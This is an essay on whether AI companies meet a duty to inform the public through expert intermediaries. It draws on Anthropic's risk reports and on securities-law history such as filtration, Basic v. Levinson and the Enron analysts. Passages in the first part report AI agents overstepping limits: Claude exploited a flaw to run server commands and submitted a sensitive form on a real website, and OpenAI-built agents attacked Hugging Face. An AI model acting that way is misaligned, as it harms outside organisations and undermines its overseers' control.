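# Expert intermediaries and the disclosure of AI risk to the public

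## What AI companies disclose, to whom it is owed, and who reads it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish long, technical documents about the dangers of those models. Most of the people who would suffer if something went wrong will never read them, but journalists, academics, safety organisations and government staff do. These readers are intermediaries, meaning people or bodies that read a disclosure and pass on its contents, or act on them, for those who do not read it. Securities lawyers have long cited intermediaries in defence of company filings that ordinary investors ignore, and AI companies can make the same argument. Its strength depends partly on how the intermediaries behave and partly on what a company owes the people it puts at risk.

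In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page Risk Report. The Next Web judged the most serious item to be one in Section 4 (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block a conversation if the model is helping someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026 these did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so nobody could find a suspicious conversation later without going back to the raw transcripts.

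Anthropic went back and had one of its own models scan every message people had sent in those eleven months. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people try to break the safeguards on purpose. Staff read those 62, found no clearly concerning misuse, and judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the risk in the real world. The company also said the discovery made it think other similar failures were more likely.

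Most coverage led with something other than the finding about the filters. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) opened with an unreleased model and Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of misalignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". One outlet discussed Section 4 at length and so reported the finding, but anyone who followed the main story could easily have missed it.

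### System cards and risk reports

A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model to report the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA says a model card should include basic facts, intended and foreseeable uses, performance measured across different groups and settings, the training data, and ethical caveats. "System card" originally meant an account of how several models work together on one task, but companies now use the two names more or less interchangeably for the document that comes with a release.

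Present-day cards cover much more than the 2019 list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has sections on weapons, automated AI research, hacking ability, harmful requests and the model's conduct as an agent (when it carries out tasks on a computer by itself). Anthropic concludes that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. The card also reports that, in agent tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is relevant to customers deciding whether to give the model access to a computer, and may also matter to other people its actions could affect.

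A risk report is a company's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why it considers that danger acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out what the company's reports must contain. Every three to six months, the company must describe how its models might cause catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can and tend to do, and the safeguards in place. It must also estimate the remaining risk and explain whether, and why, the benefits justify it. The policy permits redactions for legal reasons and to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but the company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, shows one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]".

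When Anthropic raised its misalignment estimate, it repeated the new rating in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 but referred to the August Risk Report for the explanation, so anyone who wants the reasoning has to read both. Anthropic wrote both documents about its own work. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

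These documents are hard to read even for people who do little else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August 2026 report, called it "a rough one to fully get through" and found several of its claims hard for an outsider to evaluate. One is that Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour makes hidden, widespread misalignment somewhat unlikely in its current models. Outsiders struggle to judge this because only Anthropic has had that experience. The documents also come out quickly, with the Risk Report and at least three system cards published between mid-August and mid-November 2026. By the last of them, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, concentrated on what was new.

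Unsurprisingly, the general public does not read these disclosures. In a comment that NTIA quoted in its 2024 report, Berkeley researchers called long cards "incredibly important" but said that they did not serve users or the people AI systems affect.

### Why a company owes the public an account

An epistemic asymmetry is the gap between what a company knows about the risks it creates and what the people exposed to those risks know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outsiders as bearing the risks of outcomes that "they have little ability to scrutinize or contest".

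On one argument, the duty to disclose a risk comes from both imposing it and knowing about it. Knowledge alone is not enough, since most experts know things that would be useful to strangers, and nobody thinks they owe every stranger a briefing. Suppose a factory owner stores an explosive chemical beside a town. The owner knows how much there is and how often the cooling fails, but the townspeople cannot find out by looking. The owner's silence keeps them from moving away, pressing for better cooling, opposing the permit or going to court before an accident, and telling them would take the owner little effort. The owner also has a duty to investigate, since someone who deliberately avoids measuring the cooling failures can hardly plead ignorance afterwards. Anthropic accepts something close to this in its policy, where it promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and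 sharing what it finds.

The factory's customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, and they can buy elsewhere, but its neighbours have no such protection. Catastrophic AI risks also fall on people who aren't customers. If one of the 50,000 contractors had got real help with a pathogen, it could have infected anyone, whether or not they subscribed. Another reason to think the duty runs to everyone is that a company may make judgements on everyone's behalf. Anthropic does this in each Risk Report when it weighs the dangers of its models against their benefits to the world. People who had no say in that judgement have a claim to hear the reasons for it.

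In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". The legal obligation is weaker. After agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI published a detailed account of the attack. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, pointed out that no rule had required that level of detail. Legislators have started to ask who should be told. In a follow-up letter about Anthropic's security incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, asked the company about disclosure to "any government body, affected party, or the public".

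People who buy nothing from an AI company can still act on what it discloses, by voting, writing to legislators and joining lawsuits. This seems to weaken one objection to a duty to inform people who aren't customers, which is that a subscriber who learns of a faulty safeguard can cancel, but a person with no subscription can do very little, and perhaps nobody owes people information they cannot use. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expected transparency to help "consumers, the public, and future policymakers" make better decisions, a list that extends beyond customers.

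Secrecy is sometimes justified, which narrows the duty to disclose. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, among other things, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It told the White House and the relevant government agencies more directly. The public can reasonably demand enough information to judge how large a risk is and whether the company has good reasons for accepting it, but not a list of vulnerable websites.

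### The defence

A company that publishes such documents, knowing that few people will read them, can argue as follows.

1. Experts can read and understand the documents.
2. Enough of them will.
3. They pass on what matters to the public, or act on it themselves, for instance by pressing the company to repair a fault.
4. The public thereby ends up as well informed, or as well protected, as the company owes it to be.
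5. So the company has met its duty to the public.

Anthropic's policy already contains parts of this argument. The company wants the judgements of outside reviewers to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public". It also defines a "significantly redacted" report by what "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important for evaluating the risk, so the reader it imagines is an expert.

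Evidence can show whether experts are able to read the documents, whether they do, and what they do next, but it cannot settle how well informed or protected the public ought to be. A company could be right about the experts and still have set that standard too low. The argument also assumes that the documents contain the important facts, which Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not. The Next Web noted that the report left out the contractor platforms altogether because the company had not thought of them as a place where risk could arise. Even a skilled reader of that report could not have warned anyone about the filters. Anthropic has since raised its February estimate of the risk from very low to low.

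Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication alone can produce well-founded trust, since many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. They propose that auditors examine non-public information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. The public would still depend on experts under this scheme, perhaps more than it does now.

### Three meanings of "discharge"

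Discharging a duty means doing everything it requires. People use "discharge" for at least three different achievements, and how strong the defence looks depends on which one they mean.

Some duties require a result. A parent must see that a child eats, and a grandparent can do the cooking, but if nobody cooks, the parent has failed. Understood this way, the duty to disclose requires that the people exposed to a risk know of it or that somebody has protected them from it. A newspaper or an inspector can do this on the company's behalf, but if they miss the finding, the company still has not met its duty.

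Other duties require only reasonable steps. A shopkeeper who puts a clear sign by a wet floor has done enough, even if a customer walks past it looking at a phone. Whether the duty is met then depends almost entirely on how clear the sign is. NTIA discussed easy ways to make disclosures clearer, including short standard labels modelled on food labels, and versions at several levels of detail to suit both lay people and researchers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has an executive summary of about four pages. That summary is a reasonable step towards informing the public if someone outside the field could learn from it what went wrong and how much it mattered.

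A person or company can also discharge a duty by handing the task to someone who accepts it. A lifeguard may leave the beach when another lifeguard agrees to take over, but not merely because there are strong swimmers in the water, since none of them has agreed to keep watch. Most readers of system cards haven't agreed to anything either, so a reporter who skips Section 4 has broken no promise to the public or to Anthropic. The external review described in Anthropic's policy is closer to a handover, because a reviewer would receive a nearly complete copy of the report and agree to publish an assessment of it, including whether the redactions were fair. But the policy requires this review only when a report is both significantly redacted and covers a model capable of automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with an oversight role at the company, asks for one. The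 Trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

The numbered argument concludes that the public is in a good enough position, so it is about a result. Someone who says instead that the company published everything it could, and that the rest is up to readers, is applying a different standard, which is whether the company took reasonable steps. That standard may be right, but it needs its own defence, including evidence that the company had grounds to expect readers to do the rest.

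### Five questions for any intermediary

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access, expertise, independence and a clear way of reporting. The same requirements apply to journalists, academics and government bodies, and four of the questions below are based on them. This section adds the question about protection because an expert can fully understand a document without the public learning anything from it.

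1. Access: does the intermediary see what matters, including whatever the company redacted or left out?
2. Capacity: has it the skill to understand the material, and the time to get through it while the findings are still current?
3. Independence: is it free of the company? Money and personal ties count here, and so does the wish to keep the company's goodwill.
4. Onward reporting: does its finding reach the people exposed to the risk, in words they can follow?
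5. Protection: are those people then better protected than if nobody had read the document?

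## How securities disclosure protects investors who never read it

US companies whose shares trade publicly must file an annual report (the 10-K), three shorter quarterly reports (10-Qs) and, when they offer new shares, a prospectus. Congress created this system after the crash of 1929, through the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) administers it. Lawyers noticed very early that most shareholders would never read the filings, and their explanation of how the filings could help those shareholders anyway depends heavily on the share price.

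### Douglas, the Wheat Report and filtration

William O. Douglas, a law professor who later chaired the SEC, discussed the new Securities Act in a 1933 article, "Protecting the Investor". He did not expect the Act to do much for small investors directly. Those who needed guidance would get "small comfort" from balance sheets and contracts, because they lacked the training to use them or were too intent on a quick profit to care. He did expect the duty to tell the truth to prevent some frauds. He also thought that, "whenever there is a broad market", some people would have the time, money and intelligence to work through a company's filing. The market price would reflect these experts' judgement, and investors who wanted advice could get it from them.

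Investors can benefit from experts through advice or through the share price. Those who take advice have to ask for it, understand it and act on it, while those who rely on the price only have to buy or sell. Douglas's condition that the market be broad also matters, because experts have little reason to study a share that hardly anyone trades.

The SEC quoted this passage at length in *Background for a Re-examination of Disclosure Policy*, a chapter of the 1969 Wheat Report, named after Commissioner Francis Wheat. The number of Americans who owned shares directly had grown from about 6.5 million in 1952 to 26.4 million in 1968, and Wheat's study group asked whether the SEC should write its rules for the unsophisticated investor, the serious student of finance, or an imaginary "reasonable" investor in between. The group thought the question might have no answer. It observed that in practice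 only a skilled analyst could use the detailed financial schedules in the 10-K, and that such facts reached average investors through "a process of filtration", in which brokers, bankers, investment advisers, publishers of investment advice and occasionally lawyers played "a vital role".

Filtration in this sense is mostly advice. The group expected it to become more important, partly because membership of the Financial Analysts Federation had risen from 2,422 in 1950 to 11,752 in 1967. More people were also leaving their money with pension funds and mutual funds, whose managers read the filings and made investment decisions for them.

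The Wheat Report describes some benefits that come before anyone outside the company reads the disclosure. Companies about to register shares often clean up their affairs first. One disclosed that it had made interest-free loans to its officers, directors and stockholders, that they had repaid everything, and that it would make no more. Underwriters, the banks that bring new shares to market, also have to investigate a company while it drafts the prospectus. Their findings sometimes led them to cut the offering price substantially or abandon the sale.

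### How a filing changes the price

Suppose a chemical company has ten million shares trading at $50 each, which values the company at $500 million. In a note on page 143 of its new 10-K, the company discloses that it must clean up a polluted site at an expected cost of $60 million. Nobody outside the company knew about the site before.

1. An analyst at an investment fund reads the note, compares it with the cost of similar clean-ups, and takes $60 million off her estimate of the company's value. That comes to $6 a share, so she now thinks a share is worth $44.
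2. The fund sells its shares. Other traders who have done the same sum sell too. Some who own no shares borrow them and sell those, hoping to buy them back more cheaply later, which is known as short selling.
3. At $50 there are now more sellers than buyers, so the price falls. Selling still makes sense at $48 and at $45, but at about $44 it stops being worthwhile.
4. A week later a nurse puts some of her savings into 100 shares. She has never heard of the site and has read nothing. She pays $4,400, where she would have paid $5,000 before the filing.

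The nurse gains because she does not overpay. But people who already owned shares lose $6 a share when the price falls, whether or not they read the note. Whoever bought from the fund at $49 also loses.

In *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984), the law professors Gilson and Kraakman tried to explain how prices could respond so quickly to public facts that most traders did not know. They call a market "efficient" if its prices reflect new information quickly. They restated their explanation twenty years later in *MOME in Hindsight*. When every trader knows a fact, the price reflects it immediately. When only professionals know it, their trading moves the price almost as fast, as happens with most of the contents of a 10-K. Inside information takes longer, because other traders have to infer it from unusual movements in price or volume. Even something nobody knows for certain may eventually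 affect the price, as many people's forecasts combine. How many traders learn a fact depends on what it costs to find, check and analyse, so requiring companies to publish information makes prices more efficient by lowering those costs.

In *The Essential Role of Securities Regulation*, Goshen and Parchomovsky (2006) concluded from this kind of reasoning that "Securities regulation is not a consumer protection law." They think the law's job is to maintain a competitive market among "information traders", the analysts and professional investors who research companies for a living. Disclosure duties reduce the cost of finding facts, and bans on fraud reduce the cost of checking them. Bans on insider trading stop executives from taking the profits that would otherwise pay for outside research. The law relies on these professionals to price securities, even though executives know more, because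 professionals compete with one another and can apply what they learn about one company to others in the same industry, while executives have something close to a monopoly on their information.

The nurse is what Goshen and Parchomovsky call a liquidity trader, someone who buys because she has savings and sells because she needs cash. She benefits indirectly, through more accurate prices and easier trading. She may also benefit because analysts monitor managers. Judges rarely second-guess an honest business decision, but analysts can downgrade a company for a bad one. However, analysts who work for investment banks have reasons to stay friendly with the companies they cover.

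This theory helps an AI company less than it might seem to. Goshen and Parchomovsky set aside the idea that the law exists for small investors, although they acknowledge that courts and Congress took it seriously for decades. In 1971, for example, a federal judge wrote in *Feit v. Leasco* that prospectuses "should be intelligible to the average small investor". Goshen and Parchomovsky therefore do not argue that a company owes small investors an explanation and delivers it through experts. They also confine their theory to securities that trade on stock exchanges. Someone who believes that a company has a duty to the public needs a further argument to show that serving professionals fulfils it.

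### Suing over a statement nobody read

The price mechanism entered American fraud law through a merger dispute. In 1976 Combustion Engineering began merger talks with Basic Incorporated, a supplier to the steel industry. Over the next two years Basic publicly denied that it was in talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, arguing that Basic's statements had kept the price down.

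A person who sues for fraud normally has to show that she relied on the false statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), former shareholders sued together in a class action, which would have been unworkable if each of them had to prove this. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that the shareholders had relied on the company's statements. The majority quoted an earlier judge's description of the market as "the unpaid agent of the investor". It reasoned that someone who trades at the market price relies on that price, which reflects what the company has told the public.

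The majority needed to believe only that "market professionals generally consider most publicly announced material statements" and thereby affect prices. It did not adopt a detailed theory of how quickly or completely prices absorb information. A "material" fact is one that a reasonable investor would probably consider significant. The court had set that threshold fairly high in an earlier case because it feared that managers would otherwise bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

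Three of the nine justices took no part in the case, and two of the remaining six dissented on reliance. Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, pointed out that the court had no staff economists and could not test theories about markets. He also asked what it meant to rely on the "integrity" of a price when many people buy a share because they think its price is wrong. He thought the ruling also fit poorly with a law meant to get information to investors. The majority replied that investors pay attention to disclosures because they want to make money, and would go on doing so. That is a good answer for the fund's analyst, but it gives the nurse no reason to read the disclosures, and under the theory she doesn't need to. The court restated the presumption in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014).

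The truth can also reach investors through the price, even when a company lies. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Basic could defeat the presumption by showing that "market makers", the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell a share, already knew about the talks. It could also show that news of the talks had "credibly entered the market" and cancelled the effect of the denials. Lawyers call this the truth-on-the-market defence. Suppose the chemical company denies in a press release that it has any polluted sites, but every analyst has already read a government inspector's account of the site and the shares trade at $44. The nurse believes the press release, buys at $44 and loses nothing, because the price already reflects the pollution. The company lied to her, but it may not have to pay her.

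This is probably the closest securities law comes to the argument that a company can satisfy everyone by informing experts. But the company has to show that the truth reached the market. In *In re Seagate Technology II Securities Litigation* (1992), a case about a disk drive maker, the two sides submitted "competing volumes of contradictory analysts' reports" and press articles as evidence of what the market knew. A federal judge in California refused to decide the case for the defendants without a trial, because they had to show that the share price was not systematically biased.

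According to Mustokoff and Mazzeo, who write for a law firm that represents investors, defendants have lately become more inclined to raise the defence early, when a judge is deciding whether shareholders can sue as a class. The U.S. Department of Justice has argued in a brief that the defence does not belong at that stage. Mustokoff and Mazzeo add that companies struggle to prove that the truth reached the public with sufficient "intensity and credibility". One case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit concerned asbestos in Johnson & Johnson's talc products. The trial court examined six disclosures that investors said had partly corrected the company's statements, including a law firm's press release announcing that new documents were coming. It decided that the company had failed to rebut the presumption for any of them.

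A company that wants to rely on what experts knew cannot simply point to a disclosure on page 143. By that standard, Anthropic could not rely much on the section of its August Risk Report about the missing bioweapon filters, since most coverage did not lead with it.

### Warnings written for everyone else

The SEC never relied only on filtration through experts. The Wheat Report records that the commission thought "special efforts" were needed to bring the risks of unusually speculative share issues to the attention of ordinary investors. It therefore developed the "introductory statement", a plain warning at the start of the prospectus.

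A footnote extends "similar considerations" to companies in a line of business that has never been publicly held and about which securities professionals have "no special expertise", citing a 1966 SEC release about The Wolf Corporation. The extension makes sense because filtration works only if the intermediary understands the material better than the customer does, and in a new kind of business a broker may understand little more than anyone else. The footnote is about share offerings, but the same reasoning seems to apply whenever a company discloses information that intermediaries are still learning to evaluate.

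The study group also considered filtration somewhat less important for new shares than for shares already trading. From 1920 to 1967, investors spent only about $1 on new shares for every $31.70 they spent on existing ones, but dealers earned more for selling new shares and had to sell them quickly, so buyers faced more pressure. A new share also has no trading price yet for experts to correct. The SEC was therefore most anxious to address ordinary investors directly when they could rely least on the price to protect them.

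In 1998 the SEC adopted plain-English rules for prospectuses. Companies must write the cover page, summary and risk factors in short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, without legal jargon. The rest of the document can stay technical. A prospectus is therefore written partly for ordinary investors and partly for analysts. The law holds companies liable if it is false.

Clear sentences help less when a document has too many of them. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Loughran and McDonald found that the Fog Index, a common formula based on sentence length and the share of long words, was a poor measure of readability for financial documents. The file size of the 10-K was a better measure.

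### Does anyone do the reading?

In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz identified a problem with perfectly efficient markets. Suppose the fund spends $20,000 on finding and checking the note about the polluted site. If the price fell to $44 the moment the 10-K appeared, the fund could not sell for more than that and would have wasted its money. Funds would soon stop reading filings, and prices would stop reflecting them. To recover the $20,000, a fund with 10,000 shares to sell must get an average of at least $46 for them, so the price must stay too high for long enough to let it do so. Gilson and Kraakman describe the result as an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". The investors who buy from the fund as the price falls pay for its research, and most of them have not read the note either.

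Bad news is also harder to trade on, because a trader who owns no shares can act on it only by selling short, and in the early 2000s most professionals did not do that. Gilson and Kraakman cite an SEC study in which only about 43 percent of mutual funds had charters that allowed short selling. In the six months to April 2003, just 236 of roughly 9,000 registered investment companies sold short. Borrowing shares also gets more expensive as opinions about their value diverge, which is when short selling would be most useful. All this left Gilson and Kraakman more sceptical than in 1984 about the institutions that make markets efficient, although they later argued in *Market Efficiency after the Financial Crisis* (2014) that the crash of 2007–2008 had not disproved the theory of market efficiency.

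Very few people seem to open the filings when they come out. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) found that from 2003 to 2012, investors requested the average public company's 10-K from EDGAR, the SEC's public database, only 28.4 times in total on the day of filing and the day after. The median company got nine requests on the filing day, according to a passage from the study reproduced in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports? Nobody* (2018). These counts leave out people who get filings through commercial services such as Bloomberg, and those people are the most likely to trade on the filings.

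The theory can hold even if few people read disclosures, since one well-funded reader can move a price. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, found a pattern one would expect if filtration were working. Between 2008 and 2011, the average user visited EDGAR only a few times a quarter, while a small group used it almost daily and opened many filings. The theory still depends on whether such readers notice the important things.

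In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) tested this with the annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014. They compared the wording of each report with that of the report for the same period a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. One of these, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six distinct words, for a score of 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares two of eight with the first sentence, for a score of 0.25.

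Every month the researchers sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the companies whose reports had changed least and selling short those whose reports had changed most. Each company entered the portfolio in the month after its report came out and stayed for three months. The strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percent a month more than standard measures of risk would explain, or up to about 7 percent a year. When the researchers counted only changes to the risk factors section, the figure was 1.88 percent a month, or more than 22 percent a year.

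If professionals had been reading the changes carefully, prices should have moved when the reports came out. On average, prices did not move until the following months, as the news behind the changes emerged in other ways. These moves did not later reverse, which suggests the changes contained real information. About 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone.

The medical company Baxter shows how this can happen. In its 10-K for 2008, Baxter warned that it might face "additional charges" over its Colleague infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and food into the bloodstream. Its next 10-K, published on February 23, 2010, warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and used the word "recall" 50 percent more often. The share price barely moved. In late April, *The New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening their rules on such pumps, and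 in early May it reported a recall of Baxter's. The shares lost more than 20 percent in the two weeks around those articles. Anyone who bought in March paid a price that did not reflect a warning Baxter had already published.

Grossman and Stiglitz's argument predicts some delay, but it does not easily explain this much. Cohen and colleagues found that the strategy required little trading and that the companies to sell short were fairly large and cheap to borrow, so anyone willing to compare two documents could have profited. They think investors weren't paying attention. The average 10-K had grown to about six times its 1995 length, and companies print last year's figures next to this year's but not last year's prose. The effect was weaker when many investors had downloaded both years' reports together or when companies pointed out the comparison in the text. It may have shrunk since the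 study appeared. Gilson and Kraakman note that some such anomalies fade or vanish once researchers publicise them.

Other evidence is more favorable to disclosure. In December 1980 the SEC began requiring managers to reveal anything material that made their latest results a poor guide to the future. Fox, Durnev and colleagues (2003), in *Law, Share Price Accuracy and Economic Performance*, found that share prices moved more independently of the market after the change, probably because they reflected more facts about each company. Together with *Lazy Prices*, this suggests that required disclosures do affect share prices, but that professionals can overlook a changed paragraph for months.

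More disclosure may also widen the gap between skilled and unskilled traders. Di Maggio and Pagano (2014), in *Financial Disclosure and Market Transparency with Costly Information Processing*, built a model in which "speculators" are good at interpreting financial information and "hedgers" are bad at it. A seller looks for buyers one at a time. If the seller publishes detailed information, a hedger who comes across the asset has to consider that a speculator may already have studied the details and turned it down, so the hedger offers less. Speculators know that this leaves the seller with poor alternatives, and they lower their offers too.

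In the model, disclosure also helps hedgers avoid expensive mistakes. Hedgers can be better off with the information even while speculators gain a larger advantage over them, and the seller has the most reason to prefer silence. But if hedgers can also see much of what others are trading, disclosure may drive them out of the market. Where hedgers find information very hard to interpret, Di Maggio and Pagano suggest that a regulator might do best to let only sophisticated investors buy. Their model fits privately traded assets, such as bundles of loans, better than shares on a busy exchange. This seriously limits how well it applies to the nurse, whose protection came from a public price that other people had already corrected.

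### Protection for people who learn nothing

A newspaper article about the polluted site helps the nurse only if she sees it, understands it and changes her mind about the purchase, and a broker's warning helps only if she has a broker. When the price has already fallen to $44, she needs neither, because she pays roughly what the shares are worth even if she knows nothing about the site. The market then passes the test of protection without any onward reporting to her.

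One might object that the price she pays would be fair even if companies disclosed nothing. Fox and colleagues set out the reasoning, which follows from market efficiency. Suppose ten companies look identical and each would be worth $50 a share, except that one has a hidden liability of $6 a share and nobody can tell which. Traders who know the odds will pay $49.40 for a share in any of them. An investor who buys one share in each pays $494, which is what the ten shares are worth. The nurse, who buys shares in only one company, overpays by $5.40 a share if she picks the bad one and underpays by 60 cents if she picks any other. If this is right, disclosure does less for people who spread their savings widely than its defenders tend to claim. It still matters to someone who puts her money into a single company, and Fox and colleagues argue that accurate prices benefit the whole economy by directing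 money to better uses.

A share price can protect people only when they buy or sell shares. The shares in the example fell by $6 because the company had to pay for a clean-up. If the law had allowed it to leave the site alone, the price might have stayed at $50, even if pollution was getting into the groundwater. A fall in the share price does not help a family living next to the site. They need someone to tell them about the water or to make the company clean it up. It is far from obvious whether people exposed to the risks of AI have any protection that works as automatically as a price.

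## Enron and the analysts who had the filings

Enron was a Houston energy company that had turned from running gas pipelines to trading energy contracts. Jickling (2002), in *The Enron Collapse*, wrote that it had a reputation as one of the best-managed businesses in the United States only months before its bankruptcy in December 2001. Its shareholders, including thousands of employees who held company stock in their retirement accounts, lost tens of billions of dollars. Filtration through experts should have worked here if it works anywhere, because Enron's shares traded in a broad market and at least fifteen Wall Street firms paid specialists to study the company.

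### What Enron disclosed and what it hid

Enron filed its annual report for 2000 in April 2001. Seven paragraphs in Note 16 to the accounts described deals with a "related party", meaning a business with close ties to the company or its managers. Enron did not name this party there, or the "senior officer" who ran it. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report on the collapse, points out that readers had to turn to page 29 of the proxy statement for shareholders to learn that the officer was Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer. Fastow therefore had an interest on both sides of the deals.

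Some of these deals were supposed to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments, with the related party acting roughly as an insurer. Enron reported about $500 million of revenue from them but did not explain how the related party could afford to pay that much. The related party turned out to be relying on Enron's own shares, so it could not cover Enron's losses if those shares collapsed too.

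In another deal Enron sold the related party some unused fibre-optic cable for $30 million in cash and a promise of $70 million more. It recorded a profit of $67 million, so the cable had apparently been worth about $33 million. The investors behind the buyer accepted the price because Enron had promised to cover their losses, but Enron left that promise out of the note. Enron also mentioned that it might have to settle some contracts early if its share price or credit rating fell too far, but it did not disclose that the amount was $4 billion.

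Even the ordinary profits were hard to check. Under mark-to-market accounting, Enron recorded the present value of all the profit it expected from a long gas contract when it signed the deal. If it expected to earn $1 million a year for twenty years, it reported today's value of all twenty years' profit at once. *Forbes* warned in 1993 that a company doing this would need more and more deals to keep its income rising.

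The Senate staff concluded that nobody could have found much of the fraud just by reading the filings, because Enron had hidden it in inflated valuations and in entities whose debts did not appear on its balance sheet. A careful reader could not have proved that Enron was lying, but could have found good reasons to distrust the profits, and an investor doesn't need proof of fraud to decide that a share costs too much.

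### The people who worked it out

In September 2000 Jonathan Weil, a reporter, questioned the profits of Enron and other energy traders in the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*. James Chanos, who ran a New York investment firm, read the article and then read Enron's filings. He noticed that Enron earned little on the money it invested, that its executives were selling a lot of shares, and that the accounts were very hard to follow. In November he began selling Enron's stock short. The price stayed between about $70 and $80 until February 2001 and then began a steady decline.

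Bethany McLean asked "Is Enron Overpriced?" in *Fortune* that March. She quoted analysts who liked the company but admitted they could not work out how it made money. In May the Off Wall Street Consulting Group, an independent research firm, told its clients the shares were worth $30, about half their price. It had found Fastow's role in the related-party deals and calculated that a sale of fibre-optic cable had added four cents a share to one quarter's earnings, enough for Enron to beat expectations.

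These sceptics were right about Enron, for reasons they had found in public documents months before the scandal broke. They may look better in hindsight than they did at the time, because people tend to forget the short sellers who were wrong about other companies.

### Fifteen analysts and their ratings

The analysts whose opinions reached the public mostly worked on the "sell side", for firms that sell shares to investors. Their full reports generally went to clients, and other people usually saw only an earnings forecast, a target price and a rating, such as "buy", "hold" or "sell". Thomson Financial, a data company, gave the Senate the ratings of fifteen of Enron's analysts.

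| Date in 2001 | Latest news | "Buy" or "strong buy", out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Shares falling since March | 13 |
| October 17 | $1 billion charge; press report on Fastow's partnerships | 15 |
| October 24 | Fastow leaves his post | 12 |
| October 31 | Formal SEC investigation; shares at $13.90 | 10 |
| November 8 | Enron to correct over four years of accounts; shares at $8.41 | 10 |
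| November 28 | Credit rating cut to junk; rescue merger abandoned | 4 |

At *The Watchdogs Didn't Bark* (2002), a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Senator Lieberman pointed out that on November 8, 2001, two-thirds of the analysts were still recommending Enron's shares. The company filed for bankruptcy 24 days later.

Four of the analysts testified that Enron had misled them along with everyone else. Curt Launer of Credit Suisse First Boston described visiting a busy trading floor in 1998. According to later news reports, Enron had staged the activity, though its executives denied this. Enron did deceive people, but Launer also knew of Off Wall Street's objections, because large investors had brought them to him, and he thought they were easy to answer. Chanos had met Launer and an analyst from Salomon Smith Barney early in 2001 to ask about the warning signs. He testified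 that one analyst had told him, "this is a 'trust me' story".

Launer treated disclosure as a reason for confidence. Two days after the newspaper report on the partnerships, he wrote that Enron had "fully disclosed" them and that its board, auditors and lawyers had examined them. According to a statement in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters*, another analyst had drawn comfort from the credit rating agencies because they had inside information that he lacked. The agencies rated Enron's debt a safe investment until four days before the bankruptcy. The SEC, which relied heavily on auditors and boards, reviewed none of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997. These watchdogs seemed to support the same conclusion, but they were partly relying on one another.

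### Conflicts, complexity or overload

The law professor John Coffee calls auditors and analysts gatekeepers, or "reputational intermediaries", because they stake their reputations on the information they vouch for. In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee (2002) warned that the collapse was becoming a "Rorschach test" in which commentators saw whatever they already believed, but he considered it a clear example of how gatekeepers fail. He told Multinational Monitor (2002) that some managers will always overstate their income, and that the real question is why gatekeepers don't catch them.

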